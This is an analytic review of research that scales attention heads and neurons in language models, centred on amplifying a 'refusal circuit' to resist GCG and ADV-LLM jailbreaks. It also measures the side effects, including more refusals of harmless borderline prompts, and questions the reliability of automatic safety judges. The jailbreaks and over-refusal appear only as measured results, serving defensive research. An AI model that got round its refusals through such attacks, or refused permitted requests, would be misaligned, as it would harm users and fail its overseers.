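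Chu and colleagues checked how much the selection depends on the particular prompts by repeating it five times, each time with a random 80% of the pairs. The refusal directions hardly changed, with cosine similarities of at least 0.92 (1 would mean identical directions). Using the same overlap measure as Li and Subramani, they found overlaps of 0.79 to 0.97 between the sets of refusal heads and 0.72 to 0.91 between the sets of neurons. Guanaco had the lowest value on every measure. These results suggest that small changes to the prompts have little effect, but two random 80% samples share about four-fifths of their prompts, so considerable overlap would be expected anyway. A fresh set of 51 pairs would be a harder test. Chu and colleagues did not include the detection heads in this check, so the stability of those heads is unknown.

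The standard edit doubles the output projections of the top 3% of heads on each of the two head scores and multiplies the columns of the top 1% of neurons by 1.5. LLaMA-3 has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons, so the edit covers about 31 detection heads, 31 refusal heads and nearly 4,600 neurons. That's a small share of the model, but far more than the one head Yu and colleagues scaled.

### Scaling one group, then several

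The harmful requests come from AdvBench, a standard collection. Chu and colleagues gave them to the models without any attack and under two published attacks, GCG and ADV-LLM, which are meant to get past refusals. Llama-Guard, a classifier from Meta, labelled each response safe or unsafe.

Five of the six models already gave safe responses to at least 99% of plain requests, so there was little to improve. The sixth, Guanaco, went from 64% to 88% with all three groups scaled. There was much more room for improvement under attack. Each cell below gives the percentage of safe responses under GCG and then under ADV-LLM.

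| Components scaled | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72 / 14 | 55 / 10 | 40 / 9 | 6 / 10 | 27 / 3 | 53 / 8 |
| Detection heads | 97 / 37 | 68 / 79 | 79 / 26 | 8 / 17 | 52 / 4 | 91 / 50 |
| Refusal heads | 92 / 54 | 75 / 57 | 65 / 16 | 18 / 26 | 46 / 4 | 88 / 15 |
| Neurons | 96 / 23 | 70 / 44 | 66 / 12 | 22 / 44 | 88 / 41 | 91 / 42 |
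| Both kinds of head | 99 / 89 | 87 / 92 | 86 / 48 | 30 / 41 | 56 / 12 | 93 / 19 |
| All three | 97 / 27 | 95 / 99 | 87 / 68 | 45 / 71 | 89 / 43 | 100 / 29 |

Scaling each group raised the safety rate in every model under both attacks, though sometimes by only a point or two. Scaling all three groups raised the average rate across models from 42% to 85.5% under GCG and from 9% to 56% under ADV-LLM. The main results come from a single run per condition, but many of these effects are far too large to be noise. The smaller differences are less certain, since the rates Chu and colleagues report for the unedited LLaMA-3 under GCG range from 72% to 84%.

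The selection procedure finds something to amplify in all six models, but how much each group matters varies between models. In Qwen2.5, amplifying the neurons produces nearly all of the gain, and adding both kinds of head raises the rate by only 1 point under GCG and 2 under ADV-LLM. In LLaMA-2, doubling the detection heads alone raises the rate under ADV-LLM from 10% to 79%.

Scaling more of the circuit sometimes lowered the rate of safe responses. With both kinds of head doubled, LLaMA-3 gave safe responses to 89% of requests under ADV-LLM, but scaling the neurons as well cut this to 27%. Scaling the neurons alone raised the rate from 14% to 23%. The full edit also lowered LLaMA-3's safety rate on plain requests from 100% to 91%. The problem doesn't seem limited to one dataset. On a second collection of harmful requests, also under ADV-LLM, doubling the heads raised LLaMA-3's rate from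 63% to 98%, but adding the neurons dropped it to 49%, lower than with no edit.

Qwen3 has a similar reversal in a different place. Doubling its detection heads alone raised the rate under ADV-LLM from 8% to 50%, but doubling the refusal heads as well lowered it to 19%. If these components formed a simple chain, with each stage passing on a stronger signal, strengthening a later stage shouldn't undo the gain from an earlier one. The combined change may be too strong for the model to keep working normally, which the study's sweep of scale factors can help address.

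Chu, Sun and Weng had already scaled detection and refusal heads alone in a 2025 workshop paper, *How to Make LLMs Safer?* They reported that LLaMA-3's safety rate rose from 77% to 99% under GCG and from 15% to 99% under ADV-LLM. Their GCG result closely matches the later study's, and their ADV-LLM result is 10 points higher.

Chu and colleagues attribute the large joint gains to "coordinated interactions" among the components. But a joint gain in a percentage can exceed the sum of the separate gains even when the components are unconnected, as in the previous section's example of two heads. It's fairer to add the separate gains in log-odds and convert the total back. For Mistral under ADV-LLM, this predicts a safety rate of 48%. The actual rate with all three groups scaled was 68%, so the groups may reinforce one another in that case. In the other eleven combinations of model and attack,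 the actual rate is below the prediction in nine and above it by at most about 4 points in two. Mistral under GCG, for instance, reached 87% where the prediction is 97%. The check is rough, because each safety rate pools many different prompts, but it gives little sign overall that the three groups reinforce one another.

### Making the edit permanent

Chu and colleagues had so far scaled the components' outputs while the model ran. They then scaled the weights themselves and saved the result as a new model. For each of the six models, they used the combination that had done best in the results above, so they chose and tested each edit on the same benchmark.

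This choice probably didn't inflate the results under GCG much. In five models, the full edit had the highest rate under GCG, and in LLaMA-3 it trailed the edit to the heads by only 2 points. The choice matters more for the claim that the same edit works in every model, since the full edit did badly in LLaMA-3 under ADV-LLM. There is also some doubt about which edited version of LLaMA-3 was tested. The best version scaled only heads and scored 63.34% on the MMLU benchmark elsewhere in the study, but the permanently edited LLaMA-3 scored 63.12%, exactly the figure for the version that includes neurons.

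They also regenerated the GCG prompts against each edited model, which is harder to withstand than prompts made for the original.

| Model | Safe responses, regenerated GCG (%) | Harmless borderline prompts refused (%) | MMLU accuracy (%) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 | 77 → 98 | 38.8 → 45.3 | 66.6 → 63.1 | 10.05 → 10.85 |
| LLaMA-2 | 53 → 87 | 69.4 → 64.2 | 47.6 → 43.9 | 11.62 → 18.35 |
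| Mistral | 36 → 62 | 31.6 → 48.3 | 59.1 → 55.8 | 9.90 → 10.90 |
| Guanaco | 10 → 18 | 19.7 → 26.2 | 33.8 → 33.7 | 10.51 → 11.70 |
| Qwen2.5 | 30 → 70 | 18.8 → 28.0 | 74.0 → 71.3 | 9.41 → 13.00 |
| Qwen3 | 53 → 89 | 26.1 → 35.9 | 72.6 → 69.2 | 13.07 → 15.94 |

In their introduction, Chu and colleagues report an average rise from 43.2% to 69.7%, based on the first column, but the values in that column average 70.7%. The average would be 69.7% if the edited Qwen3 had a safety rate of 83%, the rate they give in a separate comparison of judges. One of the two Qwen3 rates must be a mistake or come from a different run, but the one-point difference in the average doesn't affect the argument.

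The gains are much smaller with regenerated attack prompts than with the original ones. Qwen2.5 reaches 70% instead of 89%, Mistral 62% instead of 87%, and Guanaco 18% instead of 45%. These smaller gains are the relevant ones for someone who wants to defend a model, but the original prompts are arguably a better test of a claim about the circuit, because both models receive the same text and only the weights differ. With regenerated prompts, the comparison mixes the effects of the edit and the new wording.

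Chu and colleagues also ran a GCG test five times with different random seeds, and the edited models' rates had standard deviations of at most 3.6 points. The edited Mistral averaged 95% in that test, compared with 62% under regenerated prompts. That gap is too large to be sampling noise, so the repeated runs seem to have used attack prompts made for the original models. The runs show that the larger gains are repeatable, but not how much the smaller ones would vary.

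Results under two further attacks were uneven. Under AutoDAN-HGA, the edit raised Mistral's safety rate from 3% to 70% and Qwen2.5's from 4% to 93%, while Guanaco's rose only from 2% to 25%. Under PAIR, Qwen3's rate rose from 48% to 94%, but Qwen2.5 reached 20% and Guanaco 6%.

### What the edit does to ordinary text

Chu and colleagues tested whether the edit affected other abilities using four multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU (academic knowledge), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation), PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) and WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to). They report an average loss of 1.7 percentage points, but the average across their 24 pairs of results is about 2.0.

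Some losses were also larger than the average. Qwen2.5 dropped 7.7 points on PIQA and 5.4 on WinoGrande, and LLaMA-2 dropped 4.8 on WinoGrande. Every model lost between 2.7 and 3.7 points on MMLU except Guanaco, whose score had little room to fall because it started not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The edit raised LLaMA-2's perplexity on Wikipedia text from 11.62 to 18.35, an increase of 58%. A perplexity of 11.62 means that the model is about as uncertain of each next word as if it were choosing among 11.62 equally likely ones. Perplexity rose by 38% in Qwen2.5 and by between 8% and 11% in LLaMA-3, Mistral and Guanaco. Chu and colleagues call the increases modest, which is fair for those last three. In LLaMA-2, the amplified components clearly affect how the model predicts ordinary encyclopedia text, so they do more than control refusal.

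### Refusing harmless requests

An edit that made a model refuse more of everything would also raise its safety rate, so the clearest test of specificity uses requests that look harmful but aren't. Chu and colleagues used 1,000 such prompts from *OR-Bench*, a benchmark by Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024). A language model created the prompts by rewriting harmful requests into harmless ones that other models might still refuse, such as "What are some legitimate ways to protect my assets from being discovered?"

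After the edit, refusals of these prompts rose in five of the six models, by 6.5 points in both LLaMA-3 and Guanaco, 9.2 in Qwen2.5, 9.8 in Qwen3 and 16.7 in Mistral. Refusals fell by 5.2 points in LLaMA-2. Chu and colleagues conclude that the edit "sharpens the semantic decision boundary" and doesn't cause blanket rejection.

They are right that this isn't blanket rejection. Even Mistral still answers more than half of the borderline prompts, and the edit affected attacked harmful requests more than borderline ones. Mistral's odds of refusing a borderline prompt roughly doubled, while its odds of responding safely under regenerated GCG attacks almost tripled. For LLaMA-3, these odds rose by factors of 1.3 and about 15. An edit that increased the tendency to refuse equally on every prompt probably wouldn't produce such a large difference, but the comparison can't rule this out because attacked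 and borderline prompts differ in many ways.

But a sharper boundary would mean that a model refuses more harmful requests *without* refusing more harmless ones. In five models, the boundary also moved towards refusing. Errors in the benchmark are too small to explain this. Cui and colleagues estimate that about 1.8% of the prompts that pass their filter are actually harmful, so correctly refusing those could account for at most 1.8 points of any rise in refusals. Chu and colleagues counted refusals by keyword matching, which came within 2.4 points of GPT-4's judgement in the two models for which Cui and colleagues give a comparison.

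Other ways of making models refuse harmful prompts often make them refuse harmless ones too. Across 32 models, Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between refusing harmful prompts and refusing harmless ones. Most of the defences they tested, none of which involved circuits, raised both. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes the same trade-off in Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers amplified two internal features associated with refusal, which a separately trained network had identified in the model's activations. Stronger amplification made the model refuse more unsafe prompts, but it also refused more safe ones and scored lower on benchmarks. Strengthening the refusal circuit therefore has roughly the side effects we would expect from making a model more cautious by any means, so the rise in refusals of harmless prompts doesn't count against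 the circuit in particular.

### What the heads write on harmless prompts

Whether scaling can discriminate between prompts depends on how much the components write on each one. Chu and colleagues measured this in three models by averaging, for each kind of input, how much the heads write along the refusal direction at the last token of the prompt. Each table cell gives the average for the detection heads, then for the refusal heads.

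| Input | LLaMA-2 | Guanaco | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 0.065 / 0.235 | 0.112 / 0.425 | 0.276 / 0.976 |
| Borderline harmless requests | 0.017 / 0.145 | 0.038 / 0.173 | 0.082 / 0.356 |
| Difficult maths problems | 0.006 / 0.117 | 0.010 / 0.084 | 0.019 / −0.054 |
| Difficult knowledge questions | 0.014 / 0.119 | 0.009 / 0.096 | 0.033 / 0.066 |
| Easy harmless requests | 0.020 / 0.148 | 0.027 / 0.140 | 0.049 / 0.259 |

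Difficult harmless inputs produce the lowest values in all three models, lower even than easy requests, so the heads don't respond to just any hard or unusual input.

The refusal heads also write towards refusal on harmless prompts, though. In LLaMA-2, they write 0.148 towards refusal on easy, harmless requests, which is 63% of what they write on harmful ones. Doubling them therefore pushes a harmless request towards refusal almost two-thirds as hard as a harmful one. The proportion is 33% in Guanaco and 27% in Qwen3, so scaling is more selective there. The heads have some selectivity even though the selection score didn't guarantee any. The table covers only plain requests, so it doesn't show how strongly the same heads write when an attack has disguised the request, which is the condition in which scaling had its largest effects.

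Before any edit, LLaMA-2 refuses 69% of borderline harmless prompts, yet both groups of heads write slightly less towards refusal on those prompts than on easy ones. A stronger signal from these heads at the end of the prompt therefore doesn't seem to cause the refusals. The signal might appear once the model has started answering, or the refusals may depend on other components, including the neurons, which the table leaves out.

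In Qwen3, doubling the detection heads had slightly more effect than doubling the refusal heads under GCG (91% against 88%) and far more under ADV-LLM (50% against 15%). It also had more effect in LLaMA-2 under ADV-LLM (79% against 57%). Yet on harmful requests, the detection heads write only about a quarter as much along the refusal direction as the refusal heads do. If scaling worked only by adding up direct contributions to that direction, doubling the detection heads should have had much less effect.

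This suggests that much of the detection heads' effect comes through later components that react to the heads' output, as Chu and colleagues' account predicts. It is the best evidence in the scaling results that the effect involves more than a push along the refusal direction. It is not conclusive, because the refusal direction varies in both length and orientation across layers, so values from early and late heads may not be on the same scale. It also does not identify which later components react.

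### The comparison with steering

Comparing the circuit edit with ordinary steering could show whether the circuit's own response to the prompt contributes anything. Chu and colleagues made this comparison in three models under GCG attacks. Adding their refusal direction to the residual stream raised the average safety rate from 62% to 83%, while the circuit edit raised it to 98%.

Chu and colleagues don't give the strength of the steering vector, and the result depends on it. Steering barely changed the safety rate in LLaMA-3, from 81% to 82%, but raised it from 59% to 96% in Qwen3, close to the circuit edit's 100%. A stronger vector might have done as well as scaling in LLaMA-3 too, or it might have ruined the model's answers. To learn about the circuit from this comparison, a researcher could adjust the steering vector until the model refuses as many borderline harmless prompts as the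 scaled model does, and then compare safety rates. Chu and colleagues don't report how often the steered models refuse such prompts.

The same comparison includes SmoothLLM, a defence that runs the model on several altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. It reached an average safety rate of 97% without using any information about the model's internals, so a very high safety rate does not by itself show that someone has found the mechanism of refusal. The pattern of effects across components and prompts could distinguish a circuit from other ways to make a model safer, but a comparison with steering at a single, unstated strength helps very little here.

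### Who decides what is safe

Most of these figures rest on Llama-Guard's labels, which call for caution. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of responses could raise the share of harmful ones that a judge labels safe by up to 24 percentage points. An edit that changes a model's writing style could therefore raise its measured safety even if its responses stayed just as harmful.

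*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more critical of automatic judges. It compared four judges, including a version of Llama-Guard, with 6,642 human labels of responses to harmful requests, most of which involved an attack on the model. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges did little better than chance. On some kinds of request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were mostly wrong, so agreement between them doesn't guarantee accuracy.

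That result doesn't carry over directly to Chu and colleagues' experiments, because another judge had already flagged every response in the audit as harmful, so easy cases such as flat refusals are largely missing. Many of the responses in Chu and colleagues' experiments must have been flat refusals, and Llama-Guard was probably much more accurate on them. The errors in the audit also tend to make attacks look more successful, and models less safe, than they are. Such errors matter for a scaling experiment if they change when the weights do. *A Coin Flip for Safety* raises this possibility for defences that make a model produce garbled text, but doesn't test it.

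Chu and colleagues also tried three other ways of judging the responses. When Anthropic's Claude 4.6 Opus labelled the responses under regenerated GCG, the average gain was 22 points, compared with 26.5 under Llama-Guard, and all six models improved. This makes it unlikely that the whole gain comes from errors in Llama-Guard's labels, though two unrelated judges can still make the same mistakes.

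They also searched the responses for typical refusal phrases, such as "I cannot". The list includes "However" and "Instead", which also appear in many helpful answers. In most cases, the results resemble Llama-Guard's, including the collapse in LLaMA-3 (from 92% to 24% under ADV-LLM when the edit includes the neurons). But with all three groups scaled, Qwen3's safety rate under ADV-LLM rose from 8% to 29% according to Llama-Guard, while the share of its responses with a refusal phrase only rose from 8% to 9%. Doubling both kinds of head in Guanaco raised its safety rate on plain harmful requests from 64% to 85%, but the share of responses with a refusal phrase fell from 57% to 48%. In these cases, the extra safe responses don't look like refusals. They may be deflections, or the model may have stopped making sense.

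On the second collection of harmful requests, the two measures moved in opposite directions. The full edit lowered Guanaco's safety rate on plain requests from 63% to 38% by Llama-Guard's labels, but raised the share of responses containing a refusal phrase from 39% to 82%. The edited model may apologize and then comply, or the phrase list may be matching ordinary words. Telling which would require reading the responses.

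A human annotator labelled 100 responses from the main experiment, taken from all six models under GCG, without knowing which model had produced each one or whether it had been edited. The annotator judged 68% of the original models' responses and 94% of the edited models' responses to be safe. On the same responses, Claude's figures were 70% and 96%, and Llama-Guard's were 63% and 78%. The increase was 26 points for the annotator and Claude, but only 15 for Llama-Guard. The sample may not be typical, because Llama-Guard rated only 43% of the original models' responses safe in the main experiment as a whole.

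The annotator was told to call a response unsafe only if it contained harmful content that someone could act on, and incoherent and off-topic answers counted as safe. This rule is sensible if the goal is to keep harmful instructions away from people. But it has a serious drawback for testing a refusal circuit, because damaging a model also produces gibberish, and the same edits raised perplexity in all six models. A separate category for incoherent answers would have shown how much of the 26-point gain consists of refusals.

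## How behaviour follows the scale factor

In their main results, Chu and colleagues use one scale factor for each group of components, 2 for the heads and 1.5 for the neurons. Repeating an edit at many factors and plotting the behaviour against α gives a dose-response curve, a term from pharmacology. A small dose of a drug may do nothing, a larger one may help, and a very large one may poison the patient. Scaled circuits can go through similar stages, so the meaning of a result at one factor depends on where that factor lies on the curve.

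### Turning a head down past zero

The capitals experiment by Yu and colleagues is an early example. Each prompt stated a false capital for one of 248 countries. To find heads that favour the memorised answer, they used logit attribution. A transformer computes the score (logit) of each possible next token as the inner product of the final residual stream and a vector $u$ belonging to that token. Each head's write is one term in the stream, so its direct contribution to Warsaw's lead over London is

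$$\langle W^O_h z_h,\; u_{\text{Warsaw}} - u_{\text{London}}\rangle$$

The formula leaves out the final rescaling step and anything later layers do with the write.

They calculated this for all 384 heads of Pythia-1.4b on 200 prompts. The unedited model had answered half of these with the memorised capital and half with the false one. They then tried a range of factors on the most promising heads and chose the combination with the strongest effect, which was head 7 in layer 15 (they call it a memory head) at α = −0.7. This edit changed the answer to the false capital on 86% of the tuning prompts where the model had given the memorised one. On the full set of prompts, it raised the share of false capitals by 60 percentage points, to 86.2%, though the abstract gives 88%.

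A negative factor reverses a write, which is a different test from removing it. Suppose that Warsaw's score is 1.5 higher than London's, and that the head supplies 1 of this lead. Ablating the head leaves Warsaw ahead by 0.5, so the answer is still Warsaw. Scaling the head by −0.7 lowers Warsaw's lead by 1.7, which puts London ahead by 0.2. The answer flips even though the model didn't need the head to answer Warsaw. Setting α = 0 tests whether the model needs the head. A reversed write may also be a vector that the head never produces in normal use, and later layers may react to it in ways unrelated to the head's usual role.

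The edit also changed the form of the answers. The number of responses beginning with "The capital of", the country's name and "is" rose from 7,961 (13%) to 57,440 (91%), and 92% of those 57,440 gave the false capital. The unedited model had often named neither capital, and most of those responses only repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". By subtraction, responses with neither capital fell from about 31% to 10%, so roughly a third of the 60-point gain came from this group and not from memorised answers. Yu and colleagues suggest that turning the head down may help the model copy from the prompt, but they didn't test this.

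Edits that favoured the memorised answer had much less effect. Turning the memory head up, or turning down a head that promotes the capital in the prompt, increased memorised answers by at most about 7 points, although an increase of 57 points was possible. One reason, Yu and colleagues suggest, is that models seem to store facts largely in their MLPs, so scaling attention heads may not be enough.

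Later work fits this explanation. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (Basu, Morariu and colleagues, 2025) patched components in three larger models. Patching about 10 heads was enough to disrupt answers the models took from a supplied text, but disrupting answers from memory took more than 30 heads, and MLPs mattered more. If a remembered capital depends on so many components, strengthening one should add little.

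Surprisingly, though, reversing a single head cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. The two edits may differ so much because the prompt for the single-head edit already contains "London", a strong alternative that the model can give once "Warsaw" is no longer the most likely answer. To test memory, Basu and colleagues replaced the answer in the text with something meaningless, such as a dash, so their prompts contained no such alternative.

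The average over all prompts also hides differences between them. The unedited model gave memorised capitals more often for countries that appear frequently in its training text. Turning down the memory head removed this pattern, but turning up the head that promotes the capital in the prompt did not. Turning up that head also had little effect when the false capital was a well-known city.

Yu and colleagues tested the edit on facts from other domains using the same head and scale factor, −0.7, that they had chosen for the capitals task. The edit failed on these facts, but without measuring its effect across a range of factors, we can't tell whether the head has no role in recalling them or whether −0.7 was the wrong factor.

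The best factor varies even within one task. On the capitals task, the factor was −2.8 for Pythia-2.8b's memory head and −6.8 for GPT-2 XL's. For Pythia-1.4b, one plot uses −1.5 on the same head that is scaled by −0.7 elsewhere. Several of the other factors are exactly 10 or −10, which suggests that the search stopped there while results were still improving.

### Suppressing and amplifying a concept

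Su and colleagues got an even larger effect from reversal without tuning the factor. They picked five of the 208 heads in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, all in the later layers, whose outputs align with a direction for "French". On 3,188 questions in French, scaling these heads by −1 cut the share of answers in French from 85.35% to 1.66%. Steering along the "French" direction, at the best strength found by a search, cut it to 3.98%.

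An effect of that size can't be chance, but the count only shows which language the model used. In one example, the edited model was asked in French what the current language was, and it replied that the prompt was in English. Reversal can also remove more than the intended concept. When the "San Francisco" heads were scaled by −1, the model listed New York City, London and Chicago among five cities in California.

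Su and colleagues' experiment on an image classifier gives a fuller curve. For each label, such as "tabby cat", they chose three heads of a vision transformer and varied α between −1 and 1. Accuracy on the chosen label fell quickly as α decreased and reached 0%, while accuracy over the whole set of images was mostly preserved. They suspect that the other losses were on similar labels. They measured specificity at every factor, which is unusual, but they only weakened or reversed the heads. They acknowledge that they choose heads by correlation, so their sets may include too many or too few.

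Strong amplification made the language model repeat itself. At a factor of 10,000, the model repeatedly listed Los Angeles and then San Francisco when asked for five Californian cities. When asked which animal barks, it said that dogs aren't the only ones and then gave dogs as another example. The repeated words match the concept, which is some evidence that the heads carry it. But a factor this large can outweigh everything else in the layer's output, so the result reveals little about what the heads do at normal strength. Su and colleagues chose 10,000 after considering factors of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Because Gemma 2 normalises the output of each attention layer, its behaviour probably changes little between the larger of these factors.

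Tests on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems, used much gentler factors for a set of "reasoning" heads. Scaling these heads by 1.4 raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 84.61% to 85.44%, and scaling by 1.2 raised that of Gemma 7B from 54.36% to 56.71%. These gains of 0.83 and 2.35 percentage points amount to 11 and 31 extra correct answers on the test's 1,319 questions.

The standard error of an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is

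$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of each score is about 1.0 point for Llama and 1.4 points for Gemma, both before and after the edit. If the two versions of each model had answered separate sets of questions, the difference between their scores would have a standard error of 1.4 points for Llama and 1.9 for Gemma. The gains would then be 0.6 and 1.2 standard errors, below the conventional threshold of about 2.

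The two versions answered the same questions, which allows a more sensitive comparison. Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the edited model got right and $c$ the number that only the original got right. If the edit made no real difference, the ratio

$$z = \frac{b-c}{\sqrt{b+c}}$$

would lie between −1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. For Llama, $b - c$ is 11, so $z$ exceeds 1.96 only if the edit changed the outcome on 31 questions or fewer, for example by gaining 21 and losing 10. That would be a remarkably small number of changes, because a slight difference early in a worked solution can easily alter the final answer. For Gemma the limit is about 250 questions, so that gain might be real.

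The result is weaker still because Su and colleagues used the first 100 GSM8K test questions, without the answers, to choose the heads, and found the factors by grid search. They also describe Llama's 1.8-point drop on MBPP+, a programming benchmark, as no significant loss, and by that standard the 0.83-point gain is not significant either.

### Where amplifying the refusal circuit stops working

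Chu and colleagues scaled the detection heads and the refusal heads by every combination of the factors 2, 3 and 4, without scaling the neurons. The table gives the results when both kinds of head had the same factor and the edit covered the top 3% of heads on each score. Each cell gives the percentage of safe responses under GCG and then under ADV-LLM.

| Factor | LLaMA-3 | LLaMA-2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
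|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unedited) | 72 / 14 | 55 / 10 | 40 / 9 | 6 / 10 | 27 / 3 | 53 / 8 |
| 2 | 99 / 89 | 85 / 92 | 84 / 48 | 28 / 41 | 54 / 12 | 94 / 19 |
| 3 | 86 / 81 | 5 / 2 | 68 / 74 | 59 / 51 | 8 / 15 | 9 / 7 |
| 4 | 8 / 3 | 6 / 0 | 8 / 33 | 6 / 8 | 2 / 11 | 2 / 0 |

Under GCG, a factor of 2 raises the safety rate in all six models. A factor of 3 raises it in three models and lowers it in the other three, and a factor of 4 raises it in none. A researcher who had tested only a factor of 4 would have reported that amplifying these heads makes models less safe, and might have concluded that the heads work against refusal. The grid for 3% of heads has nine settings per model, including combinations with unequal factors, and 25 of the 54 results under GCG are below the unedited model's rate.

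These drops are much larger than the noise. Chu and colleagues found standard deviations of up to 4.8 points across repeated runs on 100 GCG prompts. But smaller differences in the grid are unreliable. Scaling the heads by 2 and the neurons by 1.5 gave Mistral a safety rate under GCG of 87% in the main results and 93% in the sweep.

A high safety rate doesn't guarantee that the model still works. Chu and colleagues measured MMLU accuracy at only two of the nine settings for 3% of heads. With the factors for detection heads and refusal heads both at 2, LLaMA-3 lost 3.2 points and Qwen3 lost 2.4. When they raised only the detection heads' factor to 3, the losses grew to 9.2 and 29.2 points.

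Yet at that second setting, LLaMA-3 gave safe responses to 100% of requests under GCG and 97% under ADV-LLM. No other setting of the heads produced higher rates. Qwen3's safety rate under GCG was 59%, slightly better than the unedited model's 53%, although it had lost more than a third of its MMLU accuracy. Someone who recorded only safety rates would have missed the damage in both models.

The study reports no MMLU scores for the settings where both factors are 3 or 4, so it's unclear what the low safety rates there mean. The edited models may have complied with the harmful requests, or they may have produced broken text that Llama-Guard labelled unsafe, perhaps because it repeated words from the request. The study's human annotator counted incoherent answers as safe, so a human check of these outputs might have given a very different curve.

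The models also tolerate different amounts of amplification in the two kinds of head. With the detection heads scaled by 4 and the refusal heads by 2, LLaMA-3's safety rate under GCG was 98%, but with the factors swapped it was 49%. The corresponding rates for LLaMA-2 were 72% and 5%. Qwen3 was more sensitive to amplification of the detection heads, with rates of 2% and 28%. A sweep that always scales both groups by the same factor would not show these differences.

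The number of scaled heads also matters. Scaling the top 1% of heads by 4 adds three copies of each head's write. Scaling the top 3% by 2 adds one copy for three times as many heads, so the total is the same. Under GCG, LLaMA-3's safety rate was 28% with the first edit and 99% with the second. The top 1% of refusal heads write more strongly towards refusal than the next 2%, so each of their copies adds more towards refusal. This might explain LLaMA-3's result, but it doesn't explain Qwen3's, which was 99% with the first edit and 94% with the second.

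A separate sweep varied the neurons' factor while keeping the heads' factor at 2. As the factor for the top 1% of neurons rose from 1.5 to 2 and then 2.5, LLaMA-3's safety rate under GCG fell from 98% to 72% and then 9%. Its MMLU accuracy fell from 63.1% at a factor of 1.5 to 55.5% at 2. The other models were much less sensitive. At 2.5, they all still gave safe responses to at least 83% of requests under GCG, and Mistral and LLaMA-2 did so for at least 97%.

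In the main results, adding the neurons to the edit lowered LLaMA-3's safety rate under ADV-LLM, and adding the refusal heads lowered Qwen3's. The sweeps give little support to the guess that these larger edits were too strong for the models to work properly.

In LLaMA-3, adding the neurons at a factor of 1.5 lowered MMLU accuracy from 63.3% to 63.1%, so the model showed no sign of general damage when the rate collapsed. In Qwen3, raising the refusal heads' factor from 2 to 3 and then 4 brought the rate back up from 19% to 35% and then 38%. If the edit had already been too strong at 2, strengthening it should have lowered the rate further. Both reversals remain unexplained.

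### Weakening whole layers

Small reductions can also break a model if they cover enough of it. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, studied SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers. He replaced the weights of each layer in turn with the average of its neighbours' weights, and labelled a layer redundant if the replacement did little harm. He then scaled nine redundant layers together by factors from 0 to 0.9. The table gives the perplexities he reports and their natural logarithms, which equal the model's average loss per token.

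| Factor | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 22.6 | 26.95 | 928 | 86,505 | 15.5 million |
| Average loss | 3.1 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 11.4 | 16.6 |

The model clearly needs some layers as a group even though it can do without each one individually. Once the scale factor is below 0.9, the loss rises much more evenly than the perplexity, so the decline is less explosive than it looks from the perplexities.

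The numbers are imprecise because perplexity was measured on only ten sentences. The paper also gives two figures for the increase in perplexity at 0.9, 49% in the abstract and 19% in the results. The 19% figure uses an unedited perplexity of 22.6, but most of the other percentages in the results imply a baseline of about 18.1, which would make the increase 49%, so one of the two baselines must be wrong.

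The factor also means something different here than in the refusal study. Wietrzykowski describes a layer as seven weight matrices and the edit as multiplying the layer's weights by α. If all seven get the same factor, the value weights and the output projection both shrink, so the size of an attention write is multiplied by about α². Three matrices shrink in the MLP, so its write is multiplied by roughly α³. A factor of 0.7 would then leave about half of each attention write and a third of each MLP write. The query and key weights shrink too, which spreads attention more evenly over the text. The collapse between 0.9 and 0.7 would therefore probably have been less abrupt if he had scaled only the output weights.

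Wietrzykowski concludes that the model needs the direction of these layers' contributions and can tolerate a small loss of strength. Scaling a contribution by 0.5 doesn't change its direction, but the model still failed at that factor, so direction can't be the whole explanation.

### What the shape of the curve adds

The curve near α = 1 is closest to the model's normal operation, because small changes disturb normalisation and later layers the least. If refusals rise a little at 1.1 and fall a little at 0.9, the circuit contributes to refusal in the unmodified model. The grid for the refusal circuit's heads has no factors between 1 and 2, so it doesn't cover this part of the curve.

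Small changes in the factor have small effects, which take more data to measure. Suppose the refusal rate is 47.5% at a factor of 0.9 and 52.5% at 1.1. If the researcher uses different prompts at the two factors, it takes about 800 prompts at each for the 5-point difference to equal two standard errors. Using the same prompts at both factors reduces this number. Recording the log-odds of refusal also helps, because they can shift even when the model's answer stays the same.

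At factors further from 1, a curve can show the range over which the target behaviour changes while other abilities stay intact. With 3% of heads scaled, this range ends for Qwen3 before the detection factor reaches 3. The end of the range is harder to locate for Mistral and Guanaco without MMLU scores at more settings, since their safety rates under ADV-LLM were still rising between 2 and 3. The same α therefore affects different models to different degrees. A fairer comparison might scale each model by the factor that raises its perplexity on ordinary text by the same amount, say 5%, and then compare changes in refusal.

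A curve can also flatten, either because the safety rate is already close to 100% or because normalisation limits how much a larger factor changes the input to later layers.

A plateau can also appear as the number of edited components increases. In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ablated between 2 and 128 neurons per layer in a 3-billion-parameter model and measured how strongly the residual stream still pointed along directions for emotions such as anger. The measure dropped sharply with the first 2 to 4 neurons per layer and then barely changed. Ablating up to 8 heads per layer produced the same pattern, and they conclude that a few components dominate the expression of emotion. But they had ranked the neurons by how much each contributed to the emotion direction, so the first few were bound to matter most on this measure. The plateau is much better evidence of how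 concentrated the signal is than of how ablation affects the emotion in the model's answers.

Once a model's other abilities collapse, the target behaviour is no longer good evidence about the circuit. LLaMA-3's safety rate of 8% with both factors at 4 doesn't refute the claim that its heads promote refusal, and a high rate in a similarly damaged model wouldn't support it.

### Choosing the factor

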